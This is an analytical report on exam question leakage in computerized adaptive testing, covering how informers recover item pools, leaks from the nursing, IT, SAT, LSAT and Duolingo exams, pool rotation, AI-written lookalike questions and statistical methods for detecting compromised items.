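Suppose the software draws the L questions of each test evenly from a pool of n, and each informer remembers a fraction h of them. The share of the pool that m informers can expect to recover takes three steps to work out:

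1. An informer's test includes a given item with probability L/n, and the informer remembers it with probability h. The chance that this person recovers the item is hL/n.
2. The chance that this person misses it is 1 − hL/n. If the informers' tests and memories are independent, the chance that all m of them miss it is (1 − hL/n)^m.
3. In every other case at least one informer recovers the item. The same holds for every item in the pool, so

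share recovered = 1 − (1 − hL/n)^m

If a pool has 500 questions and each informer remembers 70 per cent of a 30-question test, each one reports 21 questions, or 4.2 per cent of the pool. Twenty informers would recover about 288 questions, or 58 per cent of the pool, somewhat more than the list of about 200 that Kaplan compiled from 18 people. The first informer contributes 21 new questions and the twentieth only about nine, because the others have already reported the rest. Recovering 90 per cent of the pool would take 54 informers. Doubling the pool roughly doubles the number of informers needed for any given share.

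A single friend who has already taken the test is much less useful than a list that combines many people's memories. *Hypergeometric Family and Item Overlap Rates in Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Chang and Zhang, 2002) studies what happens when early test takers share information with later ones. The hypergeometric distribution gives the chance that two tests drawn at random from the same pool share a given number of questions. If the software draws tests of 30 questions at random from 500, about 15 per cent of pairs of test takers have no question in common, and only about 3 per cent share five or more.

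The chance of remembering an item varies, although a single value of h treats it as constant. *Conspiracy Theory*, Chuah's 2005 doctoral dissertation at the University of Illinois, found that recall was related to an item's difficulty, length and type, and to the test taker's ability. Chuah then simulated thefts from a multistage exam, in which the computer picks whole blocks of questions, once with these differences in recall and once with every item equally likely to be stolen. The estimated rise in scores was almost the same in both simulations, which supports using one average value of h.

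The assumption that informers work independently is less safe. Radiology residents decided in advance who would memorise which section, and a group that does this can recover more questions than the formula predicts. But a later candidate still has to learn the recovered questions, and someone who memorises only half of them gets about half the benefit.

### Fewer informers for the most used questions

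Adaptive tests use some items far more than others. An item with exposure rate r reaches the list with probability 1 − (1 − hr)^m, so informers collect the most frequently used items first. Later candidates are also more likely to get those items.

Suppose 100 of the 500 items each appear on 24 per cent of tests and the other 400 each appear on 1.5 per cent. The average is still 30 questions per test. The table compares this pool with one that the software uses evenly, again assuming 70 per cent recall.

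| Informers | Even use: share of pool recovered | Even use: listed questions on a later test | Uneven use: share of pool recovered | Uneven use: listed questions on a later test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 19% | 6 of 30 | 16% | 15 of 30 |
| 10 | 35% | 10 of 30 | 25% | 21 of 30 |
| 20 | 58% | 17 of 30 | 35% | 25 of 30 |
| 50 | 88% | 26 of 30 | 53% | 26 of 30 |

If some questions are used more often than others, seven informers would help a later candidate as much as 20 would if all questions were used equally often. A testing body that looked only at the share of the pool online would underestimate the harm, because 35 per cent of the unevenly used pool supplies most of a test.

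The gain is largest for weaker candidates. If 17 of 30 questions are on the list, someone who would otherwise answer 40 per cent correctly goes from 12 right answers to about 22. Someone who would answer 80 per cent correctly goes from 24 to about 27. Similarly, in Chuah's simulation, a small group of conspirators significantly raised the scores of lower-ability test takers.

Yi, Zhang and Chang (2006), in *Severity of Organized Item Theft in Computerized Adaptive Testing*, compared three ways of selecting items when thieves take the exam to steal questions. They concluded that the damage could be very severe. The common method of picking the most informative item and filtering it with the Sympson-Hetter lottery was the most vulnerable, probably because the software still prefers the most informative items even with the lottery.

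Yi and colleagues also found that theft did more damage early in a pool's life. If a pool is in use for 13 weeks and a list of its questions starts circulating at the end of the first week, about 92 per cent of candidates take the exam after the leak, compared with 23 per cent if the list appears at the end of the tenth week. A testing body therefore gains most from watching for leaks in the first days after it introduces a pool.

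### Nursing questions that stayed stable for years

Records of real exams show how often informers do what these calculations show is possible. The National Council of State Boards of Nursing (NCSBN) runs the NCLEX, the licensing exam for nurses in the United States. In spring 1994, it replaced a paper exam given on fixed dates with an adaptive one offered continuously, a few months after ETS did the same with the GRE.

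*Examining Changes in Item Difficulty Estimates Across Years* (Gorham and Reynolds, 2005) tracked 6,691 of the exam's items using operational data up to 2003. Reynolds worked for NCSBN and Gorham for Pearson VUE, the company that delivered the exam, so both had an interest in a reassuring result. They compared each item's first difficulty estimate from live testing with its last, and counted a change of two or more standard errors as significant.

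| Change in difficulty | Share of items | Average times shown | Average quarters in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.9% | 11,757 | 7.2 |
| Easier | 21.7% | 24,528 | 9.8 |
| Harder | 19.4% | 26,974 | 10.0 |

Leaked items become easier, so widespread leaking should have made many more items easier than harder. The difference was only 157 items, or about 2 per cent. Over 110 items showed no noticeable change even though each had appeared more than 50,000 times, across more than 14 quarters. Some of the apparent changes are noise. If the first and last estimates are equally precise, chance alone would put about 16 per cent of items whose difficulty had not changed over the two-standard-error line.

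Leaks could still have gone undetected in the data for two reasons. First, NCSBN permanently removed 200 to 300 items a year because candidates' answers no longer matched the original difficulty estimates, so the items that leaked worst may have been removed before they supplied many estimates. Second, Gorham and Reynolds calculated difficulty from candidates' final ability scores on the same exam. If many candidates had preknowledge, these scores would have been too high, and the leaked items would have looked harder than they were after leaking.

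The size of the pool can't fully explain the stability. Half of the 12 pools in the study had 1,653 items, and each candidate answered at least 60 scored questions. If informers remembered 70 per cent of their questions and all items were used equally often, about 90 informers could have recovered 90 per cent of such a pool. In the summer quarter of 2003, more than 52,000 first-time candidates educated in the United States took the exam, so fewer than one in 500 of them would have needed to take part. It seems more likely that too few nurses were collecting questions, or that their lists weren't shared widely.

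Zara notes that licensing boards can control who sees their items by requiring proof of education, whereas some other programmes admit anyone who pays. That may have helped the nursing exam, but the physical therapy federation had the same control and still found graduates systematically sharing questions.

Other exams also show little damage from ordinary exposure. *The Impact of Repeated Exposure to Items* examined people who retook a certification exam and met some of the same questions again. They changed about 15 per cent of their answers to those questions from wrong to right and about 11 per cent from right to wrong. Their advantage on the repeated questions was 0.029 logits, the unit of ability in the Rasch model, which raises the chance of answering an evenly matched question correctly by less than one percentage point. Seeing a question once evidently does little for someone who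 hasn't tried to remember it.

Measurement Research Associates compared consecutive sittings of five certification exams and found that, for most repeated items, the share of correct answers did not rise by more than 10 per cent. It concluded that reuse did not seem to help candidates. But that threshold would miss a large leak. If 70 per cent of candidates normally answer a question correctly, a third of all candidates would have to memorise the answer to raise that share by 10 percentage points.

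*Compromised Item Detection for Computerized Adaptive Testing* reports a newer check, which covered about ten days of a large continuous adaptive exam. A statistical method flagged 32 of 2,905 items in two pools, about 1 per cent, and the paper describes the programme as rather secure. Ten days is too short to measure an item's lifetime, and some of the flagged items may not have leaked.

### IT certification and the braindump sites

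Technology companies certify people's skills with exams that are often available worldwide on any day, and websites known as braindump sites sell or share the questions. Johnson, Rankin and colleagues (2019) describe an imagined but familiar case in which a sponsor spends half a year or more and tens of thousands of dollars on an exam, and most of the items are on the internet within months, weeks or even days. If each version took six months to develop and leaked after one month, the sponsor would have to keep six versions in development at once.

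The sites weren't always so useful. An article in Certification Magazine (2002) found big gaps in the content of the sites its author examined, and some listed questions without the answer options. By 2013, theft was so routine that *Extending Differential Person and Item Functioning* (O'Leary and Smith) treated preventing it as unrealistic. The paper cites Smith (2004) and Maynes (2009) for the claim that theft of new forms can begin within days or even hours of their release.

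O'Leary and Smith studied 8,350 sittings of one large IT certification exam whose 227 scored items had been heavily exposed. Ninety-five candidates got all 80 scored questions right in a median time of 23.2 minutes, or about 17 seconds per question. Each candidate also got 20 new, unscored questions. O'Leary and Smith flagged 531 candidates, 6.4 per cent of the total, whose estimated ability differed by at least two logits between the scored and unscored questions. Two logits is the difference between a 50 per cent and an 88 per cent chance of answering the same question correctly, so the threshold would miss people who had studied only part of a list of leaked questions.

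Other estimates are far higher. O'Leary and Smith cite Maynes's figure that 85 per cent or more of candidates in some high-volume programmes may have bought questions from braindump sites. Caveon, which sells test-security services, inferred from a 2009 analysis that more than 80 per cent of 598 people taking a popular exam had used such material. Caveon benefits when exam sponsors worry about cheating, and the figures come from different exams, so they don't establish a typical rate.

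Questions can become easier after only a few hundred uses. Smith (2014), in *The Susceptibility of Performance Items to Exposure*, examined seven IT certification exams from three programmes. He compared each question's first 50 administrations with its last 50, counting administrations only up to a limit set for each exam. On an exam with a limit of 237, the average score on multiple-choice questions rose. On another, with a limit of 1,650, scores rose on both multiple-choice and practical questions, but faster on multiple-choice. Multiple-choice scores stayed fairly stable on two of the seven exams.

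Smith also estimated how difficulty changed after the first 200 sittings. On all seven exams, multiple-choice questions became easier relative to the rest, while tasks that required candidates to carry out a procedure, sometimes in simulated software, became relatively harder. The practical tasks may not really have become harder, because the analysis measured each item against the others on the exam, and they would look harder whenever the multiple-choice questions became easier.

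Practical tasks probably last longer because candidates who know the task in advance still have to do it. Smith suggests that this may offset some of their higher development cost. His evidence covers only IT exams, and he considers his explanations mostly conjecture.

A nursing question could appear 50,000 times without a noticeable change in difficulty, while multiple-choice questions on some IT exams became easier within a few hundred uses. A fixed limit on uses would have retired many sound nursing questions while leaving leaked IT questions in use.

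### When changing pools helps

Wang et al. (2022), in *Evaluation of Comparability of Scores and Passing Decisions*, report that many adaptive testing programmes rotate several question pools for security, and that scores and pass decisions must be comparable across pools. This limits how quickly a testing body can rotate pools, since each new one needs enough questions and a similar range of topics and difficulty.

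Splitting a stock of questions into several pools makes it safer only under some conditions. In *The Effectiveness of Enhancing Test Security by Using Multiple Item Pools*, Zhang and Chang (2005) worked out when a candidate would see fewer compromised questions with several pools than with one large pool, assuming the software selects questions at random. They also proposed an adjusted arrangement that they found more secure than either.

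Whether rotation helps depends on the conditions. A testing body with 2,000 items could use them all year in one pool, or divide them into four pools of 500 and use each for a quarter. Suppose that 80 informers take the 30-question exam at an even pace over the year, and that each remembers 70 per cent of the questions and posts them immediately. By the end of the year, they would have recovered 57 per cent of the single pool. With quarterly rotation, each group of 20 informers would have recovered 58 per cent of its pool by the end of the quarter. Averaged over the year, a candidate would find about a third of the exam's questions online in both cases.

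Rotation helps more if the lists take time to circulate. If each question takes four weeks to reach later candidates, the average falls to 28 per cent with a single pool and to 17 per cent with quarterly pools, because each new pool makes the unfinished lists useless. Rotation is much less effective against groups like the Chinese volunteers who published GRE questions on the day of the exam.

Rotating pools also helps to contain a single theft. If 20 informers take the exam in the first week and nobody informs afterwards, a single pool loses 19 per cent of its questions for the whole year. With quarterly pools, the first loses 58 per cent and the others lose nothing, for an average of about 14 per cent. Candidates in the first quarter are worse off, but the testing body can concentrate on a smaller set of suspect questions and scores.

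These figures assume that the pools have no items in common. Zara writes that no programme has enough items to change pools every day without repeating a significant number. If half the questions in a new pool come from one that has already lost 58 per cent, 29 per cent of the new pool has already leaked on its first day. Drawing on a 1998 article by Walter Way, Zara adds that testing bodies should also limit repeated items within each level of ability, because candidates of similar ability tend to get the same questions.

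People who retake an exam add to the problem, so Zara recommends matching the waiting period to the rotation schedule. He also describes software that records which questions each person has seen and "turns off" those questions on a later attempt. This stops people from benefiting from questions they saw the first time, but it doesn't help against a shared list of leaked questions, and someone who registers under different details may get around it.

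### How testing bodies choose an interval

For exams with continuous testing, a rotation schedule based only on the recovery formula would be unaffordable. Suppose 1,000 people a week take a 30-question exam drawn from a pool of 500, and one in 100 posts the questions they remember. The third person to post would push the share of the pool online past 10 per cent, so a testing body that wanted to stay below that share would have to replace the whole pool in less than two days. Keeping the same pool for 13 weeks would require about 26,000 questions, which at $1,000 each would cost $26 million per quarter if the testing body then retired them all.

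In practice, testing bodies have settled on much longer intervals, for different reasons.

| Exam | Use and replacement | Basis for the schedule |
|---|---|---|
| GRE, 1993–94 | First pool used for 11 months | No published reason |
| GRE, about 2002 | Each pool used for an estimated two or three months | Shortened after the 1994 leak, but no published evidence for the exact interval |
| NCLEX, 1994–2003 | Data grouped by pool for each three-month quarter, with no limit on how often an item could return | Calendar and custom, with statistical checks on individual items |
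| NAEP | Each item used about four times, with about 50 of 200 replaced at each round | Mainly the cost of developing new items |
| Physical therapy, from 2011 | Continuous testing replaced by fixed dates | Evidence of organised recall |

The NCLEX had the clearest rule for removing items. For candidates whose ability was close to an item's difficulty, the programme compared the share of correct answers with the share the Rasch model predicted. It removed the item if the difference, adjusted for sample size, reached four standard errors over six months. If the adjustment used a reference sample of 400, as the published formula implies, an item with a predicted share of 50 per cent had to differ from that prediction by about 10 points. For a leak to cause that difference, one in five of the matching candidates would need to have known the item in advance. A smaller leak could therefore continue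 indefinitely, even though the rule used evidence about each item.

As late as 2005, Gorham and Reynolds were only suggesting that NCSBN consider limiting how often it used an item. They compared resting an item to leaving a field unplanted for a year. A rest could help if people forget the questions or delete their lists of them, but not if someone keeps an archive. Candidates had recognised SAT passages after 19 months.

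Later pools were similar in size. NCSBN (2012) reported about 1,700 to 2,000 items in each operational pool for the nursing exam. By the recovery formula, exposing the same share of a 2,000-item pool as of a 1,653-item pool would take only about 20 per cent more informers.

Zara wrote in 2006 that he had not seen research clearly showing whether a testing body should use more of the items in its pool, each less often, or fewer items, each more often. The later work described here gives ways to calculate the risk, but the answer depends on how many people leak items and how quickly their lists spread, which a testing body can only estimate.

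After candidates tried to reconstruct its written exam in 2009, the National Dental Examining Board of Canada published about 7,000 items with their answer options but without the correct answers, according to *Evaluating the Impact of an Intentional Item Release* (Buckendahl, Smith and Gerrow, 2017). This gave candidates without friends who had taken the exam the same access to the material as everyone else. Reading all the items at one minute each would take about 117 hours, and candidates would still have to work out the answers.

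## Digital exams with large pools: the SAT, the LSAT and the Duolingo English Test, 2023 to 2026

The nursing exam used about 2,000 questions at a time. According to the recovery formula, leaking the same share of a pool a hundred times larger would take about a hundred times as many informers. Since 2023 the College Board has run a digital SAT with a pool that it says holds hundreds of thousands of questions. Duolingo, the language-learning company, uses AI to write questions for its continuously offered English test. If the main weakness of the older exams was a shortage of questions, leaks from these two should do little harm.

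### The digital SAT and bluebook.plus

The College Board moved the SAT to computers abroad in March 2023 and in the United States a year later. Students install an app called Bluebook on a laptop and take the exam at a test centre. The College Board expected less cheating, partly because each student would get different questions, according to a New York Times report excerpted in Currier's *Students Are Finding New Ways to Cheat on the SAT* (2026).

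The digital SAT adapts in two stages. Students' results in the first half determine which version of the second half they get, and strong students get harder questions. *So You Think You Can Cheat on the Digital SAT?*, by the test-preparation company Prep Expert, explains this design and adds that students sitting next to each other may get different questions or the same questions in a different order.

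The second stage concentrates question exposure among strong students, as question-by-question adaptive tests do. Students who buy leaked questions to get a top score need to be placed in that group.

On 28 January 2026 the New York Times reported that questions from recent digital exams appeared to be on sale. The South Korean broadcaster SBS News reported that a tutor of students at well-known European boarding schools had emailed the College Board in November 2025. The tutor wrote that questions still in use had been leaking for years and had spread internationally, and confirmed that at least some had appeared in recent exams. Some of the leaked questions were apparently among the practice questions that bluebook.plus, a site probably run from China, sold to subscribers. The site had an estimated 875,000 visitors that month, though some people may have been counted more than once.

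Sellers also used the messaging service Telegram, and copies turned up on the document site Scribd. Scribd had taken many of them down, but according to Currier's excerpt, the College Board had been unable to fight bluebook.plus.

The College Board replied that cheating involved a fraction of 1 per cent of cases, that scores had stayed stable since the exam went digital and that the question pool was very large. It also conceded that people abroad had long made organised attempts to obtain and share its questions. Cho reports in *디지털로 바뀐 美수능 SAT 문제 유출 의혹…中사이트서 거래 정황* that the College Board knew of screenshots apparently taken during the exam. The two sides therefore agree that some questions leaked, but disagree about how many and how much they helped test-takers.

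### What a very large pool and stable scores can prove

Suppose each student answers about 100 questions, drawn evenly from a pool of 200,000. Two students would share 0.05 questions on average, so a complete copy of one student's exam would usually be no help to another. Even if thieves copied 20,000 questions, a buyer who memorised them all would recognise only about 10 of the 100.

Complaints about later sittings suggest that the software doesn't use the pool this evenly. A New York Times story by Saul, republished in Arabic in autumn 2026 as *خطط لمكافحة برامج الذكاء الاصطناعي للغش في اختبارات الدخول الجامعية الأميركية*, describes people copying questions in places like New Zealand, where the exam starts hours earlier, and selling them to candidates further west. Tutors and students complained that questions from the March 2026 exam were on Telegram five hours before it began in Central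 Asia. Another tutor wrote that a copy of the October exam was circulating in Europe at 1:30 a.m. on test day. The site bluebooky.com also posted versions of that exam, and some teachers said they contained real questions. The College Board declined to say whether they were genuine.

The College Board plans to change its schedule by 2027 so that candidates in different time zones no longer sit the exam several hours apart. This would achieve little if candidates in Auckland and Tashkent shared almost no questions, so the plan suggests that the software draws on a much smaller set of questions at each sitting, although the change may also be meant to reassure schools. The College Board doesn't disclose how many versions of the exam are possible, but says they differ considerably between regions and even between computers.

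Stable scores are weak evidence too, because a small group of cheats barely moves the average, as with the GRE. Camille Thompson, the College Board's vice president for test security, told Saul that the number of students scoring in the top range hadn't changed noticeably. This is a better measure than the average, because buyers are aiming for that range. But if questions have leaked at a steady rate since the digital exam began, that number would have included cheats from the start and would stay stable.

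ETS found the GRE leak by comparing countries, and a worldwide figure for the SAT can hide the same pattern. Half of 1 per cent of 1.7 million candidates, roughly the size of the American class of 2016, is 8,500. If that many people had cheated and all were in East Asia, where about 64,000 students took the paper SAT in 2013–14, they would have made up more than one in eight of the region's candidates. The College Board's estimate may be right for the exam as a whole even if some countries have a serious problem. Scores by country and by sitting would help to settle the question.

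### Copying by software and the November 2026 intrusion

Digital delivery has also made questions easier to copy. Kaplan's employees had to memorize the questions they saw, and an informer might remember 70 per cent of them, but software that can read the screen can copy every word.

A program called Auto SAT, which went on sale in March 2026 for $499, read the questions during the exam, sent them to a chatbot and marked the right answer with a small dot on the student's screen. Its users didn't need leaked questions, so a larger question pool would have made no difference to them. The College Board bought a copy, changed its software to block the program and identified four people who had used it in March.

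Lakeside School's Tatler, a student newspaper, reports that the College Board sued the alleged developers in federal court in Pennsylvania on 30 April. The College Board later dropped the case, partly because it couldn't serve the papers, according to Saul. It has since banned smart glasses and begun tracking keystrokes and cursor movements at some sites.

In late November 2026, hackers broke into the College Board systems that people use to create accounts and apply for financial aid. They obtained names, email addresses and other basic details, and triggered password resets. Hindustan Times' *American nonprofit that conducts SAT college entrance exam confirms cyberattack* quotes the College Board's statement that there was no evidence of "improper access to our repository of test scores and content". A spokesman said that the hackers had used ARTEX, an open-source AI tool, according to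 preliminary findings.

The College Board gave this assurance early in its investigation. On 30 November, five days before the next SAT, it was still trying to determine when the intruder got in, according to WSOC-TV's *Nonprofit that runs the SAT says some of its student accounts were hacked*. The assurance is plausible because the hackers are known to have reached only account and financial-aid systems, but the investigation could still prove it wrong. A large pool doesn't protect against theft of the whole question repository, because the thief gets every question at once. By contrast, if all questions were used equally often, about 1,400 test takers would have to copy every question they saw to collect half of a pool of 200,000. In 2016, a person with access to unused SAT material gave Reuters about 400 questions.

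### The LSAT's withdrawal from mainland China

LSAC, which runs the US law school entrance test, began letting candidates take the LSAT remotely during the Covid-19 pandemic. By 2025 it offered only the online version in mainland China. On 18 August 2025, according to Yona's *Online LSAT Testing To Shut Down in China Over Cheating Concerns*, it announced that it would suspend the exam there after the October sitting because of concerns about cheating.

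In LSAC's statement, *Temporarily Suspending Online LSAT Testing in Mainland China*, Krinsky attributed the suspension to organised efforts by individuals and companies to promote misconduct. She called them "increasingly aggressive" and wrote that the same companies claimed to offer cheating services for virtually every standardised test. She did not mention leaked questions, so the statement alone doesn't establish that LSAC's pool had been compromised.

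Other reports do describe stolen questions. Bloomberg Law's *Wake Up Call* (2025) summarises a Reuters investigation of cheating rings that charged $8,000 or more for a nearly perfect score. The rings hired groups to take the exam and memorise questions, then compiled and resold them. They also photographed exams with hidden high-definition cameras, both at test centres and online. In *How China Cheats Its Way Into US Law Schools*, from the conservative Washington Free Beacon, Dave Killoran, who runs the test-preparation company PowerScore, said that a Chinese whistleblower had sent him stolen questions in May 2025 and that he had recognised them as real. He is a single witness with a business interest in the exam, but he said he could check the questions because his company was the only organisation besides LSAC with legal access to those still in use.

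Suspending the exam in one country doesn't make stolen questions secret again, because the rings could still sell them to candidates elsewhere, and people can travel to take an exam, as Chinese GRE candidates did. LSAC went further in February 2026. ABA Journal's *LSAT moves to in-person testing in August after China cheating scandal* reports that most candidates everywhere would have to take the exam in person from August 2026. A supervisor in the room makes it harder to hide a camera or a stand-in, but candidates can memorise questions as easily at a test centre as at home.

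### How Duolingo produces its questions

Duolingo uses AI to supply questions for its English test. *Analytics for Quality Assurance for Item Pools (AQuAP)*, by Duolingo researchers von Davier, Zhang and colleagues (2026), describes the process. Experts specify what they need, an AI system writes the questions, and software rejects those with faulty grammar, spelling or length. Human reviewers then check the facts and whether each question measures the intended skill, and revise or discard weak ones. In a second review, two people look at every question and remove content that could disadvantage some groups. Duolingo tries the remaining questions on test takers, estimates how difficult they are and how well they distinguish stronger from weaker test takers, and adds the satisfactory ones to the pool.

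The company uses a dashboard called AQuAP to monitor the pool afterwards. Its main measure, effective bank size, is the number of items of a given type divided by the number that each test uses. A pool of 500 with 30 questions per test has an effective bank size of about 17, so about 17 tests would use it up if no question were repeated. The reciprocal of effective bank size is the average exposure rate, which here is about 6 per cent. Von Davier and colleagues recommend an effective bank size of at least 20 for high-stakes exams and call anything over 50 robust.

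These thresholds give modest protection against organised recall. With an effective bank size of 20, an informer who remembers 70 per cent of their questions recovers 3.5 per cent of the pool, and twenty such informers together recover about half. With a bank size of 50, twenty informers still recover a quarter.

The simple ratio also assumes that the software uses every item equally. The dashboard therefore multiplies the ratio by a factor between 0 and 1 that measures how evenly the items are used. A pool with an effective bank size of 40 and a factor of 0.25 has an adjusted size of 10.

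### Choosing questions by Thompson sampling

Trying out new questions before they count takes time and exposes them early. Duolingo's researchers want to put new items straight into the live exam, but then the software has to choose among questions when there is little data on their difficulty and discrimination. *S2A3* (Sharpnack, Tsigler and colleagues, 2026) uses Thompson sampling, a method William Thompson proposed in 1933 for clinical trials. For each item, the software keeps a range of plausible values for difficulty and discrimination, some likelier than others. It starts with a prediction from features such as how common a word is, and narrows the range as answers arrive.

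The software chooses each question in five steps:

1. It starts with a normal distribution for the test taker's ability, centred on the average.
2. For every available item, it draws one random set of values from that item's range, as if those were the true difficulty and discrimination.
3. It calculates r, the information that the item would provide with those values, averaged over the abilities the test taker may have.
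4. It gives each item a chance of selection proportional to w × r^β, where w is a weight between 0 and 1 for that item and β is a setting for the whole exam.
5. It picks an item at random by those chances, shows it, updates the ability estimate and repeats from step 2 with the remaining items.

The random draw in step 2 gets new questions into use. When a question's discrimination is known to be 1.0, the software always draws a value of about 1.0. For a new question whose discrimination could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5, it will sometimes draw 1.4, which makes the question look about twice as useful because information depends on the square of discrimination. The software then shows the question to some test takers, updates its estimate from their answers and stops favouring the question if it turns out to be ordinary. Until then, the question counts for less in the score, because the scoring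 averages over all plausible values of its discrimination.

Steps 4 and 5 limit exposure. Suppose one item has information of 0.4 and another 0.2. If β is 0, the software is equally likely to pick either. If β is 1, it picks the better item twice as often, and if β is 2, four times as often. Lowering the better item's weight to 0.5 makes the two equally likely again when β is 1. Repeated simulations determine the weights, as in the Sympson-Hetter method.

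### Published exposure and drift figures

Sharpnack and colleagues simulated 100,000 tests, each with 18 vocabulary questions of one kind and 9 of another. They aimed to show each question to no more than 1 per cent of all test takers, and to no more than 10 per cent of those at any one level of ability.

| Measure | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Highest exposure rate | 1% | 1.09–1.24% |
| Highest rate at any ability level | 10% | 3.47–5.98% |
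| Adjusted effective bank size | No target given | 294–302, out of a possible 595 |

The 595 must be a number of tests, as in AQuAP, not of items. If no item appears in more than 1.24 per cent of tests, a test with 18 questions of one type needs a pool of at least 1,450 items. If the effective bank size is 595 and items are used evenly, recovering half the pool would take nearly 600 informers with 70 per cent recall, compared with 17 for a 30-question test with a pool of 500. The first figure would be lower in practice, because the adjusted size is only half the maximum. These are still by far the lowest exposure rates of any exam described so far.

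Thompson sampling does not explain these results. A version of the software that ignored the uncertainty about new questions had almost the same exposure rates and accuracy, because it used the same weights. The random draws mainly help the software gather information about new questions sooner. Like the earlier simulations of exposure control, the study did not measure leaks.

There is much less evidence on drift. The AQuAP paper describes checking whether items become easier or whether people answer them faster, but it gives no drift results from the live exam and lists automatic drift detection among future improvements. *Stochastic Constrained Test Assembly for AI-Enabled Assessment Systems* (von Davier, 2026) simulates drift for a different kind of exam, with fixed 40-question forms drawn from 1,000 items. The items' difficulty changed at random, with a standard deviation of 0.05 at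 each step. Random changes in both directions are a poor model of a leak, which makes items easier.

Without strong exposure limits, the most precise methods in that simulation, including those based on Thompson sampling, used only about 120 of the 1,000 items. Two forms drawn evenly from those 120 would share a third of their questions. In a separate test, a heavier penalty on exposure cut the measured concentration of item use by 33 per cent, but the forms provided 27 per cent less information. A testing body that can write questions cheaply still has to decide how much precision to give up to use more of them.

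### Lookalike questions from public AI models

Candidates can also use AI to write questions, as Duolingo does. Wang, Prendergast and Lottridge (2025), in *New Exam Security Questions in the AI Era*, tested how closely an outsider could match the American Board of Family Medicine's certification exam. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 120 questions on four topics from public descriptions of what family doctors do. GPT-4o wrote another 40 using the board's confidential writing guidelines, detailed exam plan and sample questions.

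The researchers then converted each question into a list of numbers with BioBERT and PubMedBERT, two language models for medical text, and compared the lists by cosine similarity. A value of 1 means that two lists point in the same direction, and the researchers treated 0.65 and above as high. The table shows the range across the three public models.

| Topic | Public vs guided, BioBERT | Public vs guided, PubMedBERT | Guided questions among themselves, PubMedBERT |
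|---|---|---|---|
| Flu and viral pneumonia | 0.60–0.70 | 0.79–0.83 | 0.87 |
| High blood pressure | 0.64–0.77 | 0.84–0.87 | 0.86 |
| Mental health emergencies | 0.44–0.51 | 0.68–0.71 | 0.81 |
| Immunisation | 0.43 | 0.42–0.47 | 0.77 |

By these figures, 3 of the 12 pairings of topic and model passed the threshold on BioBERT and 9 on PubMedBERT, although the paper's text gives slightly different counts. The last column gives a baseline. A score of 0.86 is normal for two different blood pressure questions that the same model wrote with the same instructions, so a high score means that two questions cover similar material, not that one is a copy. On blood pressure, the public questions were about as similar to the guided ones as the guided ones were to each other, so by this measure the confidential guidance added almost nothing. The immunisation scores may be low partly because the public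 description for that topic was a poor match, covering a general check-up for healthy adults.

None of the comparisons involved live exam questions. The guided questions were unedited AI drafts, and the two doctors who reviewed 16 of the study's questions thought most needed some editing. The study can't show that anyone could reproduce an actual exam question, and two similar questions may have different answers.

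Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a candidate who worked through thousands of generated questions might just be studying hard. That is mostly what a medical board wants, and the National Dental Examining Board of Canada encouraged it by publishing its own items. The risk is greater for narrow topics, where the number of sensible questions is limited and a practice question may happen to contain the answer to a live one. They recommend that experts write the clinical scenario themselves and use AI only to polish it, and that boards keep practice questions apart from live ones and check new items for similarity. These measures might make an exam less like what a public model would write. Close matches also make leaks harder to detect, because a candidate who happened to practise on one may answer the live question as quickly and correctly as someone who bought it.

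## Detecting leaked questions and the people who saw them

Testing bodies search their exam records for compromised questions, which they can withdraw, and for test takers with preknowledge, whose scores they can check or cancel. Gorham and Woo (2011), in *The Importance of Data Forensic Applications in Today's Testing Programs*, call this kind of analysis data forensics. Accusing someone takes much stronger evidence than retiring a question, because a false accusation can delay an honest candidate's career, while retiring a good question by mistake costs the testing body perhaps a thousand dollars.

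### Watching an item's success rate

Items in adaptive tests are fairly easy to monitor because the software gives each one mostly to people whose ability suits it. The share of correct answers should therefore stay about the same whoever takes the exam. *Compromised Item Detection for Computerized Adaptive Testing* gives a formula that puts this share at 50 per cent for an item that nobody can guess, and about 65 per cent for one that the weakest candidates would guess correctly a fifth of the time. Exposure limits and early errors in the ability estimates make these figures approximate. If an item's success rate climbs well above its usual level, the item has become easier, and a leak is one possible reason.

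Veerkamp and Glas (2000), in *Detection of Known Items in Adaptive Testing*, borrowed a method from industrial quality control to detect such changes. They re-estimate an item's difficulty from incoming answers and keep a cumulative sum of its deviations from the original value. A small change that persists therefore eventually sets off an alarm, even if no single batch of answers looks odd.

A simplified version that works directly with the answers shows how this happens. Suppose 40 per cent of people of the right ability normally answer an item correctly. Then a list of questions circulates, a third of them learn the answer in advance, and the success rate rises to 60 per cent. The monitoring software keeps a counter for the item:

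1. The counter starts at 0.
2. It goes up by 1 for each correct answer and down by 1 for each wrong one, but never below 0.
3. When it reaches 15, the software raises an alarm.

Before the leak, the counter loses 0.2 points per answer on average, so it stays close to 0. Afterwards it gains 0.2 per answer and reaches 15 after about 65 answers. Lucky streaks can also push the counter of a sound item to 15, but this happens only about once in 6,500 answers. A testing body can choose a different alarm level:

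| Alarm level | Average answers from leak to alarm | Average answers between false alarms on a sound item |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 800 |
| 15 | 65 | 6,500 |
| 20 | 90 | 50,000 |

If 10,000 candidates a month take a 30-question test drawn from a pool of 500, each question gets about 20 answers a day. An alarm level of 15 detects the leak in a little over three days, but the whole pool produces about 46 false alarms a month. Raising the level to 20 adds just over a day to the delay and cuts false alarms to about six a month.

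The counter is much worse at detecting small leaks. If only one candidate in twelve has seen the question beforehand, the success rate rises from 40 to 45 per cent and the counter still tends to fall. The alarm then takes about 900 answers, or a month and a half, to go off.

In *Quality control of online calibration in computerized assessment*, Glas found in simulations that the cumulative sum test and two other drift tests had moderate to good power to detect changes in difficulty and guessing. But repeatedly re-estimating the difficulty of every item in a large pool takes a lot of computing, so later researchers looked for simpler methods.

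### Moving windows and slow leaks

Jinming Zhang's *A Sequential Procedure for Detecting Compromised Items in the Item Pool* (2014) compares the share of correct answers to a question in a recent batch, called the moving window, with the share among earlier answers. The procedure repeats this comparison as answers arrive without recalculating the question's difficulty, so a testing body can run it during the exam.

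Repeated testing causes false alarms. A test that wrongly flags a sound item 5 per cent of the time will eventually flag most sound items if the software runs it hundreds of times on each. Zhang therefore chose a stricter cut-off, but this makes leaks harder to find. In the example above, the share of correct answers in a window of 50 has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. With a cut-off that allows one false alarm in 10,000 comparisons, the share must jump by about 26 points to be flagged, so the rise from 40 to 60 per cent would usually go unnoticed.

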